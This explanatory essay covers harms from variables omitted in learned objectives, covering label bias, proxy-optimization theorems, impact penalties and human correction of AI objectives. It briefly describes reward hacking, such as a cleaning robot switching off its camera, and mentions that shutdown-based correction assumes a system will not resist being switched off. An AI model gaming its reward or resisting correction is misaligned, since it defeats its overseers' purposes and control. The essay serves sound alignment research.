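# Harms from variables left out of learned objectives, and how affected people reveal them

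## What it means to leave a variable out of an objective

A trained system derives its own rule from past examples, while an ordinary program follows a rule that somebody wrote. People still choose the target that the trained system predicts or maximizes. This target is called the learned objective, whether an engineer wrote it by hand or fitted it to data. A lender's model predicts whether an applicant will default, and a hospital's may predict what a patient will cost next year. Companies train chatbots to maximize the score their answers get from a reward model, which is a second model fitted to human or AI judgments of which answers are better.

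The true objective is everything that matters to the people the system acts for or on. Nobody has a complete description of it, and every learned objective falls short of it somewhere, often harmlessly. Serious harm becomes possible when something that matters a lot to someone is missing from the learned objective, because the system can then sacrifice it without lowering its score. Affected people, meaning those who bear the system's effects whether or not they use it or know it exists, may be the only ones who notice. Whether they do notice, and whether anyone hears about it in time, are mostly empirical questions, but answering them requires some definitions first.

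### Missing terms, missing inputs and missing context

A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 patients and a support programme with room for 100. Each patient in the programme gets a nurse and a weekly appointment at the clinic. Anyone who builds a model to fill the places has to decide which outcome to predict and which facts to give the model. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) explain these choices for the criminal courts in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*. This clinic predicts $H$, how much the programme would improve each patient's health, and offers places to the patients with the highest predicted $H$ first.

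Weekly appointments also burden patients with bus fares, unpaid time off work, and childcare arrangements. If this travel burden, $T$, is measured on the same scale as $H$, the true objective is close to $H - T$, while the learned objective is $H$ alone. A patient across the county who would gain 8 and lose 5 therefore ranks above a nearby patient who would gain 6 and lose 1, although their net benefits are 3 and 5. The clinic need not drop the distant patient. It could send a nurse to her, but nothing in the ranking shows that travel is a problem. Travel burden is a missing term, meaning that it matters in the true objective but does not appear in the learned one. Better data on health gains will not fix this. Nor will adding patients' addresses, because the model will use them only to predict $H$, and the ranking will still not subtract the burden of travel.

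A missing input is a different problem. Suppose another hospital diagnosed some of the patients with heart failure, and its records never reach the clinic. The target is fine, but the model lacks a fact that bears on it, so it can only return the average for everyone who looks the same on paper. If a tenth of those people have the unseen diagnosis and would gain 10, and the rest would gain 2, all of them get a score of 2.8, which is the correct average but wrong for each person. Here more data does help, and so might a human who knows the patient. Ludwig and Mullainathan make this point about judges. The algorithm has the "longer" dataset, with many more cases, but the judge often has the "wider" one, with facts about the case that nobody entered.

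Missing context is an unrecorded fact about who judged a training example, or in what situation, that changes what the judgment means. For example, the clinic cannot observe $H$ for past patients who never joined the programme, so it asks its nurses to mark old cases as "would benefit" or "would not". Some nurses decide after a home visit, others after two minutes with the file at the end of a night shift. Some mean "would benefit if we had enough staff". The table records only the yes or no, so the model learns from these answers as if they all meant the same thing. This is probably the hardest of these omissions for people working with the data to notice, since the table has no empty column to show that something is missing.

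### Measuring the right thing badly

Now suppose the clinic stops using the nurses' judgments and ranks patients by medical need, which it measures with a model that predicts each patient's medical spending next year. The objective includes need, but spending is a bad proxy for it, meaning a measured quantity that stands for a concept but doesn't match it closely. Two patients can be equally ill, but the one without a car or sick leave sees a doctor half as often and costs half as much.

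Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, write the relation as

$$\tilde{Y} = Y^{*} + \Delta Y$$

where $\tilde{Y}$ is the measured outcome that the algorithm predicts, $Y^{*}$ is the outcome of interest and $\Delta Y$ is measurement error. A gap between two groups' average predictions then splits into a real difference in $Y^{*}$, a difference in measurement error, and a difference in how well the model estimates $\tilde{Y}$ for each group. Say that two groups of patients each need £4,000 of care on average, and that one of them gets £4,000 and the other £2,000. A model that predicts spending perfectly will show a gap of £2,000, all of it measurement error. This is label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs systematically between groups, and a more accurate model reproduces it more accurately.

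The decomposition can miss an omitted term entirely, because it takes $Y^{*}$ as given. If the clinic measured need perfectly, $\Delta Y$ would be zero for everybody, but the distant patient would still spend her day on the bus, a burden that $Y^{*}$ never included.

Whether a failure counts as an omission therefore depends on whose objective sets the standard. The clinic has a real counterpart in an algorithm that predicted patients' costs and affected the care of millions of people in the US. Rambachan and colleagues offer two readings of that case. In the first, the builders wanted to predict health, found no obvious single measure of it, and used cost because it was convenient. In the second, profit-seeking hospitals and insurers wanted to predict cost, which was the wrong target for society, and the missing term is patients' health itself. The definition of the true objective takes its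 standard from the people the system acts for and upon. This settles part of the question, but those people can disagree with each other. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) assume that society agrees on the outcome of interest, but they note that it may not agree about bail, sentencing or what makes a "good employee".

### The same distinction in psychological testing

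People who design examinations have worried about this for much longer than people who design algorithms. *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 paper by the psychologist Samuel Messick, describes two threats to any test of a construct, the concept the test is meant to measure. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the concept. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where the test is too broad and scores also depend on things outside the concept. Messick's example of the second is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so that poor readers and people with limited English get scores that understate what they know.

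In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this to algorithms. They argue that a sound measure draws on all the properties thought to relate to the concept and no others. Many US school districts rate teachers by changes in their students' test scores, which cover too little of what makes a teacher effective. Income also covers too little of socioeconomic status, because an artist with a large fortune and a small income should rank higher than a ranking by income would place them. Spending on care covers too much to be a sound measure of need, because it also reflects access to care.

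Messick adds that both threats operate in all assessments, so a real case can belong in both categories. Spending, as a measure of illness, partly reflects access to care and also misses untreated illness, and both errors can affect the same patient.

Underrepresentation is similar to leaving out a term, but not identical, because it means that a measure misses part of its own concept. A clinic could measure medical need flawlessly, pass every test of validity, and still have an incomplete objective, because travel burden is not part of medical need. Messick recognized this case too. He distinguished harms caused by an invalid test from those caused by a valid one, and called the latter problems of social policy. The distinction makes no practical difference to the patient on the bus, but it matters a lot to whoever has to repair the system, because they need a better measure if the current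 one is invalid and a different target if a term is missing.

### Where the idea came from

The standard reference in management is Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), first published in 1975. Kerr observes that people find out what earns a reward and then do that, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". His formula covers both cases where the thing rewarded is a poor measure of the thing hoped for and cases where the thing hoped for isn't rewarded at all.

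Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, use a fictional office-cleaning robot to distinguish negative side effects from reward hacking. If the robot earns reward only for cleaning, and the quickest route runs through a vase, it breaks the vase. This is a negative side effect, which occurs because the objective covers one task and gives no weight to anything else in the room. If the robot instead earns reward for seeing no mess and switches off its own camera, that is reward hacking, where an easy trick satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose. Both can happen even with perfect learning and unlimited data. The usual fix for the vase is a penalty for breaking it, and they grant that this works if the designer thought of the vase beforehand. They worry about the many other things in the room that nobody thought of. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021),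 which also contains a formal model of incomplete objectives, describes side effects as the result of designers leaving out features that seemed irrelevant but turned out to matter. Usage has loosened since then. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, apply "reward hacking" to undesirable outcomes from optimizing any misspecified objective, so readers of recent work cannot assume that the term excludes omissions.

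In a 2018 economics study of bail, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and co-authors used the name omitted payoff bias for the problem that arises when an algorithm predicts one outcome but the decision also depends on others. How much this matters varies with the decision. A judge setting bail should mainly ask whether the defendant will return to court and whether the public is safe in the meantime, so a prediction of those risks covers most of what counts. A judge passing sentence also weighs culpability, remorse and what the crime deserves, which a forecast of reoffending does not measure. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, still treats bail as the easier case for this reason.

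The bail researchers also tried a partial check. They built their algorithm to predict failure to appear in court, then tested whether it did worse than judges on other things judges might care about, including re-arrest, violent crime and racial disparities. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that it did better on all of them. This is a good check, though they say it is not yet standard. But it works only for payoffs that somebody has already named and recorded, so the clinic could run it on every column in its database and still not discover the bus.

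### Why affected people might know, and why they might not

The case for asking affected people rests on that gap. The clinic's database holds bills, test results and appointments. It doesn't record the shift that a patient gave up to attend, and if she turns the place down, it records only "declined", although she knows why. Designers see what the system records, while affected people experience consequences that it doesn't, and a term missing from the objective is quite likely to be among those. Amodei and colleagues suggest a small version of the idea for their robot, which may throw out someone's belongings. They propose asking the people in the office whether they have lost anything, but add that such checks might have to be infrequent.

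The UK's benefits system, Universal Credit, offers some support. It measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month window that began on the date of the claim. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Jacobs and Wallach credit the advocacy group Human Rights Watch with reporting the fault. But the fault was an error in measuring income rather than an omitted variable, and they point out that the developers could have caught it by checking whether measured income changed with the start date. The fact that outsiders exposed a fault therefore does not show that only outsiders could have found it.

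There are also good reasons to expect affected people to stay silent. A patient ranked 400th is never told so, and may not know that the programme exists. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) reports an argument from earlier work that ignorance of how a system works makes its unjust decisions harder to contest. Even a patient who knew her rank could not tell that an equally ill stranger ranked higher, because she sees only her own case. If that is right, affected people should be better at noticing missing terms, which they feel directly, than bad proxies, which tend to show up only when someone compares groups.

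A deeper objection comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who in 2007 used the term hermeneutical injustice for the harm people suffer when gaps in shared understanding keep them from making sense of their own experience or conveying it to others. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) illustrates it with the concept of sexual assault, which gave survivors a way to describe and reckon with what had happened to them. Before people have such a concept, even sincerely asking them what is wrong may produce very little. Fricker also describes testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a listener to discount what a speaker says. People can also have the words they need and still not be understood. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026), drawing on the philosopher Kristie Dotson, lists cases where those in charge force what marginalized people say into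 their own framework or dismiss it. The clinic does this when it records the patient's "I can't get there" as non-compliance.

### Three channels, and what "reliably" would mean

Affected people's knowledge could reach designers by three main routes. Participatory elicitation means asking affected people, before or during design, what the system should take into account, which requires them to foresee harms. Complaints come after deployment and require the person harmed to connect the harm to the system and report it. Their usefulness depends on the reporting rate, the share of people harmed who report it. Red-teaming means probing a system to find harmful behavior, which requires access to the system. Anyone can type prompts into a chatbot, but a patient can't query the clinic's ranking.

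To expose omissions reliably, any of these would have to miss few of the important ones, raise few false alarms, and reveal the omissions early enough for someone to act. Suppose the clinic's ranking has ten serious omissions, and a panel of patients raises 30 concerns, six of which each identify a different one. The panel has missed four omissions, and 24 of its concerns are false alarms. It could still be worth consulting if checking a concern takes an afternoon, but not if each check needs a clinical trial.

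In practice, nobody has the list of ten. If a study reports only the omissions a panel found, the miss rate is unknown. Measuring it requires an independent source of omissions, such as faults that researchers planted or problems that people discovered another way years later. It is easier to judge whether a warning comes in time. A warning at the design stage can change the target before it harms anyone. A complaint can come only after someone has been hurt, which may be soon enough when the harm is a wasted bus journey but is too late for a person whose heart disease went untreated.

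## How optimization turns a missing term into harm

The clinic's ranking can do only limited damage by leaving out travel burden. It chooses among 1,000 patients whose journeys are already fixed, and if the patients who would gain most live no further away than anyone else, the hundred it picks will have fairly ordinary journeys. A system that also set the appointment schedule would be more dangerous, because it could change how much patients travel. If a second weekly visit added a little to $H$, the system would schedule it, and would keep adding visits as long as each one raised predicted health at all, because $T$ is not in the calculation.

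In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model this mechanism mathematically and work out when it must cause harm.

### The model

The state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that people value. The true utility $U(s)$ rises strictly with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $R(s) \le 0$, where the constraint function $R(s)$ measures what the state uses up and also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a floor $b_i$ below which it can't fall.

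The designer gives the system a proxy utility $\tilde{U}$ that includes only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. The system starts from some state $s^{(0)}$, moves only through feasible states, and in the limit raises the proxy as high as it can go. The algorithm and the path it takes are otherwise unrestricted. Here $U$ is the true objective, $\tilde{U}$ is the learned one, and every attribute left out of $\tilde{U}$ is a missing term.

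Theorem 1 says that for any continuous, strictly increasing proxy of this kind, if the state settles at some point $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every unmentioned attribute } k.$$

To prove this, suppose the system had settled while some unmentioned attribute was still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, and using those resources on a mentioned attribute would raise the proxy. So the system hadn't settled. This argument holds however much people value the unmentioned attribute, but it doesn't show that they end up worse off, and neither does Theorem 1. That depends on how much they value what they lose compared with the increase in the mentioned attributes.

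### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers value ad revenue ($A$), engagement quality ($B$), content diversity ($C$) and community well-being ($D$), and true utility is the sum $A + B + C + D$. The constraint $A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100$ represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers settle for the proxy $A + B$.

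Suppose no attribute can go below zero, the platform starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, and the system raises $A$ and $B$ together while using all available resources.

| $A$ and $B$, each | $C$ and $D$, each | Proxy $A+B$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.78 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility peaks at 20 and then falls below its starting value. Each extra unit of revenue reduces diversity by more than the last. The reduction is about a seventh of a unit at the start, one unit at $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, and seven units at $(7, 7, 1, 1)$. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers utility by almost 2.

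The proxy also works well for the first half of the optimization. Designers who ended a trial at the second row would have correctly reported a success, but they would have learned nothing about the last three rows. Choosing a different pair of attributes wouldn't help, since every pair leads to the same final utility of 14.1.

### How much worse it can get

The loss stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being have reached their floor and there is nothing left to take from them. Theorem 2 concerns what happens when a floor is very low. Its condition is that the set

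$$\{\, s : R(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact for every level of utility $u$. Loosely, this means that anyone who keeps going in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either infeasible or worse than $u$. The theorem says that this condition holds if and only if the following is true: for every $u$, however bad, every proxy that leaves something out, and every unmentioned attribute $k$, there is a number $B_k$ such that, if the floor $b_k$ lies below $B_k$, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people with utility of $u$ or less. One sufficient condition, for utilities and constraints that add up attribute by attribute, is that the value bought by a unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

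The paper describes its recommender as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but the sum of squares can't really show the effect of a lower floor. Because $-1$ and 1 have the same square, pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) has a better two-attribute example, in which utility is $x + y$, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. With a floor of zero, the system moves from $(3, 3)$, where utility is 6, to about $(4.25, 0)$, where utility is 4.25. Lowering the floor to $-100$ raises $x$ by only 0.07, to 4.32, while $y$ falls by 100 and utility drops to about $-95.7$.

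Neth raises two objections to Theorem 2. The first is that floors may not be low. Starting from $(2, 2)$ with a floor of zero, the same proxy raises utility from 4 to 4.25, so people benefit. The second is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower bound, even though optimizing a proxy can do harm in a world that has a worst case. If no state is worse than some $u$, then requiring at least $u$ excludes nothing, and without the floors the feasible states extend to minus infinity.

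Neth suggests a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Given Theorem 1, a system that settles will then leave people worse off than they started. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The recommender doesn't meet it, because a platform with no well-being and 5.77 of everything else would have utility 17.3, above today's 16. Yet the recommender still ends up at 14.1. A practical advantage of Actual Balance is that people who have never seen the model could say whether it holds. A patient can know without measuring $T$ whether an unlimited travel burden would be worse than her present care, whatever the clinic offered in return.

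### When leaving something out does no harm

Theorem 1 relies on every attribute drawing on the same resources. Suppose instead that revenue and quality compete for space in the feed, while diversity and well-being depend on a separate budget, so that $A^2 + B^2 \le 50$ and $C^2 + D^2 \le 50$. From $(1, 1, 5, 5)$ the system can reach $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ without touching $C$ or $D$, and it gains nothing by lowering them. (Nothing in the objective protects them either.)

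An omission can also be harmless when the omitted attribute rises with an included one. If well-being always equalled engagement quality, the system couldn't raise $B$ without raising $D$, and the proxy $A + B$ would lead to about $(8.16, 4.08, 0, 4.08)$. Utility would be 16.3, compared with 14.1 when the two are unconnected, although diversity would still fall to zero. This only works if the link holds while the system optimizes. Neth points out that two things can be correlated in ordinary conditions but stop being correlated once one of them is strongly optimized, which is a large part of how bad proxies fail.

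In one of Neth's examples, the attributes compete, but leaving one out of the proxy does no harm. Utility is $x + 2y$, the proxy is $y$, and the constraints are $x + y \le 5$ and $x, y \ge 0$. The system drives $x$ to zero, as Theorem 1 predicts, and ends at $(0, 5)$. This is also the best state for people, because a unit of resources always produces twice as much utility when used for $y$ as for $x$. So an attribute at its minimum isn't by itself proof of harm.

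### Employees and contracts

Economists studied the same problem in people long before it arose in recommenders. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, model an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, much as Kerr observed. For example, a nurse paid per appointment would have a reason to stop phoning patients who can't travel. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer does better to pay a flat wage. The model can therefore explain fixed wages even where good measures of output exist and employees respond strongly to incentives.

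A flat wage works because most people on a salary still do some of everything. A system with no target does nothing useful, so the nearest equivalent is to optimize a proxy weakly. Marklund and colleagues prove a result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalize a system for straying from a harmless default policy, which is chosen without knowledge of the environment or of what people want. Under a mild condition, any information about the true objective, however little, is enough for some proxy, at some level of optimization pressure, to do better than the default. The law doesn't specify that level. For the recommender, it is the level that brings the platform to $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, and the designers can't recognize that point without measurements of $C$ and $D$, which they never had.

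The second comparison, from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), is with contracts. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts leave gaps. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. The parties may not think of hurricanes, may find it too expensive to write everything down, or may know that no court could verify some of the facts. Each of these reasons has a counterpart in the design of objectives, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which nobody could define the right reward for every pair of input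 and output.

When a contract between people has a gap, courts and customs supply implied terms, so the farmer whose peas are flooded can usually expect some allowance. The clinic's ranking also has a gap, but no implied terms fill it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can draw on the same legal and social background that contracts do.

One reason they list for incomplete contracts is that someone who knows about a missing contingency may keep quiet because raising it would leave them worse off. The distant patient in the clinic has the same reason to keep quiet. Her place is worth having despite the journey, but if she reports the burden of the journey and the clinic starts subtracting $T$, she drops below the nearby patient and may lose her place.

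### Adding what is missing

The obvious repair is to complete the objective before anyone uses it. Marklund and colleagues give a lower bound on how much information this takes if a very capable system will optimize the result:

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(w)\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits that the learned objective $\hat{r}$ carries about the true one, $r^*$. On the right, $v$ is the lowest level of performance that counts as safe, and $w$ is roughly what a capable system would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary objective. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart $v$ and $w$ are. Finally, $p$ is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. When $p$ is small, the objective has to cover a great many outcomes, because most of the safe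 ones will turn out to be unavailable.

How alarming this is depends heavily on the numbers. With $v = 0.5$, $w = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, smaller than most photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by treating an outcome as an entire future, such as everything that happens to an energy grid under the control of a coding agent. Describing one such future might take terabytes, and the objective would have to cover millions or billions of them. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows perfect generalization within clusters of similar outcomes and none between clusters. People's values generalize far better than that, so the bound probably overstates the difficulty, though it's hard to say by how much.

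Even a complete list of attributes isn't enough if the weights are wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade them off at the wrong rates. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which raising one attribute requires lowering another. If the feasible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind drives true utility to $\eta$ or below exactly when some state on the frontier has utility of $\eta$ or less. The recommender's worst frontier state is $(10, 0, 0, 0)$, with utility 10, lower than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving two attributes out. A proxy that gives revenue a hundred times the weight of each other attribute lowers utility to 10.3.

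Those weights are extreme, and Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that such proxies exist, with no estimate of how often training would produce one. Milder errors do much less harm. If the designers add diversity and well-being at half their proper weight, the recommender ends at about $(6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2)$, with utility 19.0. So anyone who asks patients about the bus also needs to know how much it matters to them, though a rough idea may be enough.

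A designer who repairs an omission by adding whatever people request could also introduce a new fault, because many requests are for means to an end. A patient who asks for a hospital car, for example, probably wants the treatment at the hospital. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states: an ordinary state worth 0, a stepping stone worth $-1$, and a goal with a large reward that lies beyond the stepping stone. After each visit to the goal, the system returns to the ordinary state for a long wait. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the wait averages 1,000 steps. Someone who wants the goal will also approve of the stepping stone, and a learned objective may record this approval as a reward of, say, 5. The system then maximizes its objective by staying on the stepping stone forever, where it scores 5 a step but the true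 reward is $-1$, the worst result available. This objective has no missing term, but it overvalues the stepping stone.

### Limiting what the system may change

A different approach leaves the objective incomplete but stops the system from changing the attributes left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if those attributes don't change, and the proxy scores the included ones as the true utility would at those fixed levels, then every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. From $(1, 1, 5, 5)$ the recommender would go straight to the best state, $(5, 5, 5, 5)$. From $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ it couldn't move at all, because all the resources are in use and the restriction stops it from taking any from diversity and well-being, even though that is the only way to raise utility.

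It also requires the system to keep many things unchanged that nobody has listed. Practical methods therefore penalize change in general. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds up how much harder each possible state of the world is to reach than if the system had done nothing. A robot that breaks a vase can never return to any state with the vase intact, so it incurs a large penalty, while a robot that moves a chair can move it back and incurs almost none. Attainable utility preservation, a later method, gives the system auxiliary goals and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. These goals can even be random, because drastic actions tend to affect many goals at once.

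Both penalties depend on what the system could still do afterwards, which is different from what people have lost. The patient's day on the bus closes off none of the system's later options. Neither penalty would be likely to register it unless a designer had included her lost time in the description of the world, and a designer who had thought of that could have put it in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves expect this remedy to remain hard to implement robustly.

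### Correcting the objective in time

Their other remedy lets people change the proxy as they see its results. At intervals of length $\delta$, a person reviews everything that has happened so far and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. By Proposition 3, the best choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately, for a gain of zero. A system that may do anything to raise its proxy could add 0.001 to revenue while reducing diversity by 1,000, so any delay in switching it off risks a net loss.

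To get a better result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it takes from unmentioned attributes only what it needs to raise the mentioned ones. They then define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial R / \partial s_i},$$

which is roughly how much utility one more unit of resources would buy if the system spent it on that attribute. Theorem 3 says that if the proxy mentions the $J$ attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities, and values them as the true utility does with everything else at its current level, then there is a neighborhood around the current state in which every efficient gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. In the recommender the sensitivity of each attribute is $1/(2s_i)$. At $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ that gives 0.5 for revenue and quality and 0.07 for the other two, so $A + B$ is the right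 proxy to start with. At $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ all four are equal and the guarantee lapses. Beyond that point the proxy should have mentioned $C$ and $D$ instead.

Proposition 4 adds a condition on speed. If the system changes the world at a rate below $\varepsilon$, it changes the world by less than $\varepsilon\delta$ between interventions, and as long as a ball of that radius fits inside the neighborhood from Theorem 3, people are better off after every interval. This condition is sufficient, and a faster system might also leave people better off, but the recommender shows why correction can't be relied on without a similar condition.

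If the recommender moves one unit along its route each week, it reaches the best state after about six and a half weeks and the floor after just over fourteen. Reviewers measure true utility at regular intervals and switch the system off the first time they find it lower than before. If they check every week, they stop it in week 7, with utility at 19.97. If they check every four weeks, the reading in week 8 is still higher than the one in week 4, so they stop it in week 12, at 17.0. If they check every thirteen weeks, their first reading is 15.8, which is already lower than when the system started.

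Old information does the same damage as rare checks. Suppose the reviewers check every week but rely on complaints that take six weeks to reach them. They learn about the fall in week 7 only in week 13, when utility is again 15.8. So the interval that matters runs from when something gets worse to when someone changes the objective. It includes the time people take to notice the harm, connect it with the system and get somebody to listen, and lengthening it has the same effect as speeding up the system.

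Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process converges to the best possible state when people can hold unmentioned attributes fixed and keep updating the proxy. At each stage, the proxy mentions only the most and least sensitive attributes. From $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, trading diversity for revenue leads to $(5, 1, 5, 7)$, and trading well-being for quality then leads to $(5, 5, 5, 5)$. Neth objects that this requires someone to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and that anyone who could do so would have little need for a proxy. The model also assumes that the person knows all $L$ attributes and only has trouble communicating them to the system, whereas a real designer may not know that some of them exist.

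The reviewers' rule of stopping when things get worse requires less knowledge, and Neth recommends a similar rule. People using it need to know whether utility is rising or falling, which is difficult when effects are delayed or nobody can measure what matters. They also need to know why utility is falling, because well-being on the platform might drop due to an election or a recession, in which case switching off the recommender could make things worse. Finally, the rule assumes that the system won't prevent people from switching it off.

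## How a bad proxy fails, and how to tell it from an omission

When reviewers see that people are getting worse off, they still have to find out whether the objective leaves something out or measures the right thing badly. Giving the system more information can make a bad proxy worse, so it is not a safe repair for both faults.

### Error that differs by group

Suppose the clinic measures medical need by predicted spending, and a patient from an outlying village gets 70% of the spending that an equally ill townsperson gets. We can express a patient's need in pounds as what the same illness would cost in a townsperson. If the last place in the programme goes to someone with predicted spending of £5,000, a townsperson qualifies with a need of £5,000, but a villager must have a need of £5,000 / 0.7, or about £7,143, which is about 1.43 times as high. A villager with a need of £7,000 therefore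 misses out, while a townsperson with a need of £5,100 gets in.

The clinic could check its model for years without noticing the problem, because the model predicts spending perfectly. Villagers with a score of £4,900 do go on to cost £4,900. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) studies a fairness test that checks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. A model can pass this test on the biased measure and fail it on the true outcome. The paper's method for exposing the bias needs at least one other measure, such as a count of chronic conditions, whose relation to illness is the same in both groups. That measure also has to be fairly precise, since in the paper's simulation the noisier of two unbiased measures showed a smaller gap. The paper leaves open what to do when no such measure exists.

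The error can also depend on the decision the model informs. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) reanalyze data from the US algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need. Among patients outside the care programme, using cost misclassified 37% of those with low need as high-need and missed 39% of those with high need. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%, which is consistent with closer supervision adding to costs. A correction the clinic worked out on one group could therefore be wrong for the other.

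### When an extra input makes decisions worse

Now suppose that the clinic's records describe every patient's illness fully but don't show where anyone lives. The model can't tell villagers from townspeople, so it predicts spending of 85% of need for everybody. The prediction is wrong for each patient, but it understates everyone's need by the same proportion, so it still ranks patients correctly by need. If the clinic then adds postcodes, the model predicts spending perfectly, and villagers again have to be 1.43 times as sick as townspeople to get the same score.

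Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general version of this. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the proxy, $X$ the existing inputs and $Z$ the new one. Two models predict the proxy, $\hat{Y}_X$ from $X$ alone and $\hat{Y}_{X,Z}$ from both. Adding $Z$ changes the average squared error on the true outcome by

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y' \mid X)] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y' \mid X, Z)]\big) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z},\, Y \mid X)\big].$$

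The bracket is the improvement in predicting the proxy. It is never negative, and it counts as added error because the more useful $Z$ is for predicting the proxy, the further the model moves its predictions. The covariance shows whether those movements go in the direction of the true outcome. For the clinic's patients with a need of £1,000, the old prediction was always £850, an error of £150 each. The new prediction is exact for townspeople and £300 too low for villagers. The covariance is zero because all these patients have the same need, and the average squared error doubles from 22,500 to 45,000.

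When a single input enters the prediction linearly, the formula implies that it makes predictions of the true outcome worse if, with the other inputs held fixed, it correlates with the proxy but has either no correlation with the true outcome or one of the opposite sign. An input whose two correlations have the same sign can also do net harm, if training on the proxy gives it more than twice the weight that training on the true outcome would.

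Opposite signs can arise when a model uses arrests as a proxy for offending. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, that person has probably offended less, because fewer offenses there lead to the same record. They are also likely to offend less in future, but the police are more likely to arrest them again. A model that predicts arrests will therefore raise their score because of the neighborhood when it should lower it.

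Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined this with 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. Nobody observes true offending, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. Adding the neighborhood made predictions of offending worse when they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest history, those under heavier policing offended less. It made predictions better when they assumed those people offended sufficiently more. Model builders can't tell from the data which assumption is right, because the data show how the neighborhood relates to arrests but not how it relates to crime.

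Health data allow a more direct test, because later records show who became ill. Using a synthetic version of the records behind the cost algorithm, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs and the other on 128, leaving out demographics and past spending. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. Mhasawade and colleagues added only race to a cost model fitted to the same synthetic records. At the score where patients become eligible for consideration, the racial gap in spending closed while the gap in chronic conditions widened, so a team that checked only spending would have recorded an improvement in fairness.

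Adding people to the training data can do the same damage as adding variables. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) finds that even with fairly weak label bias, a disadvantaged group can be better off if the training data leave it out altogether.

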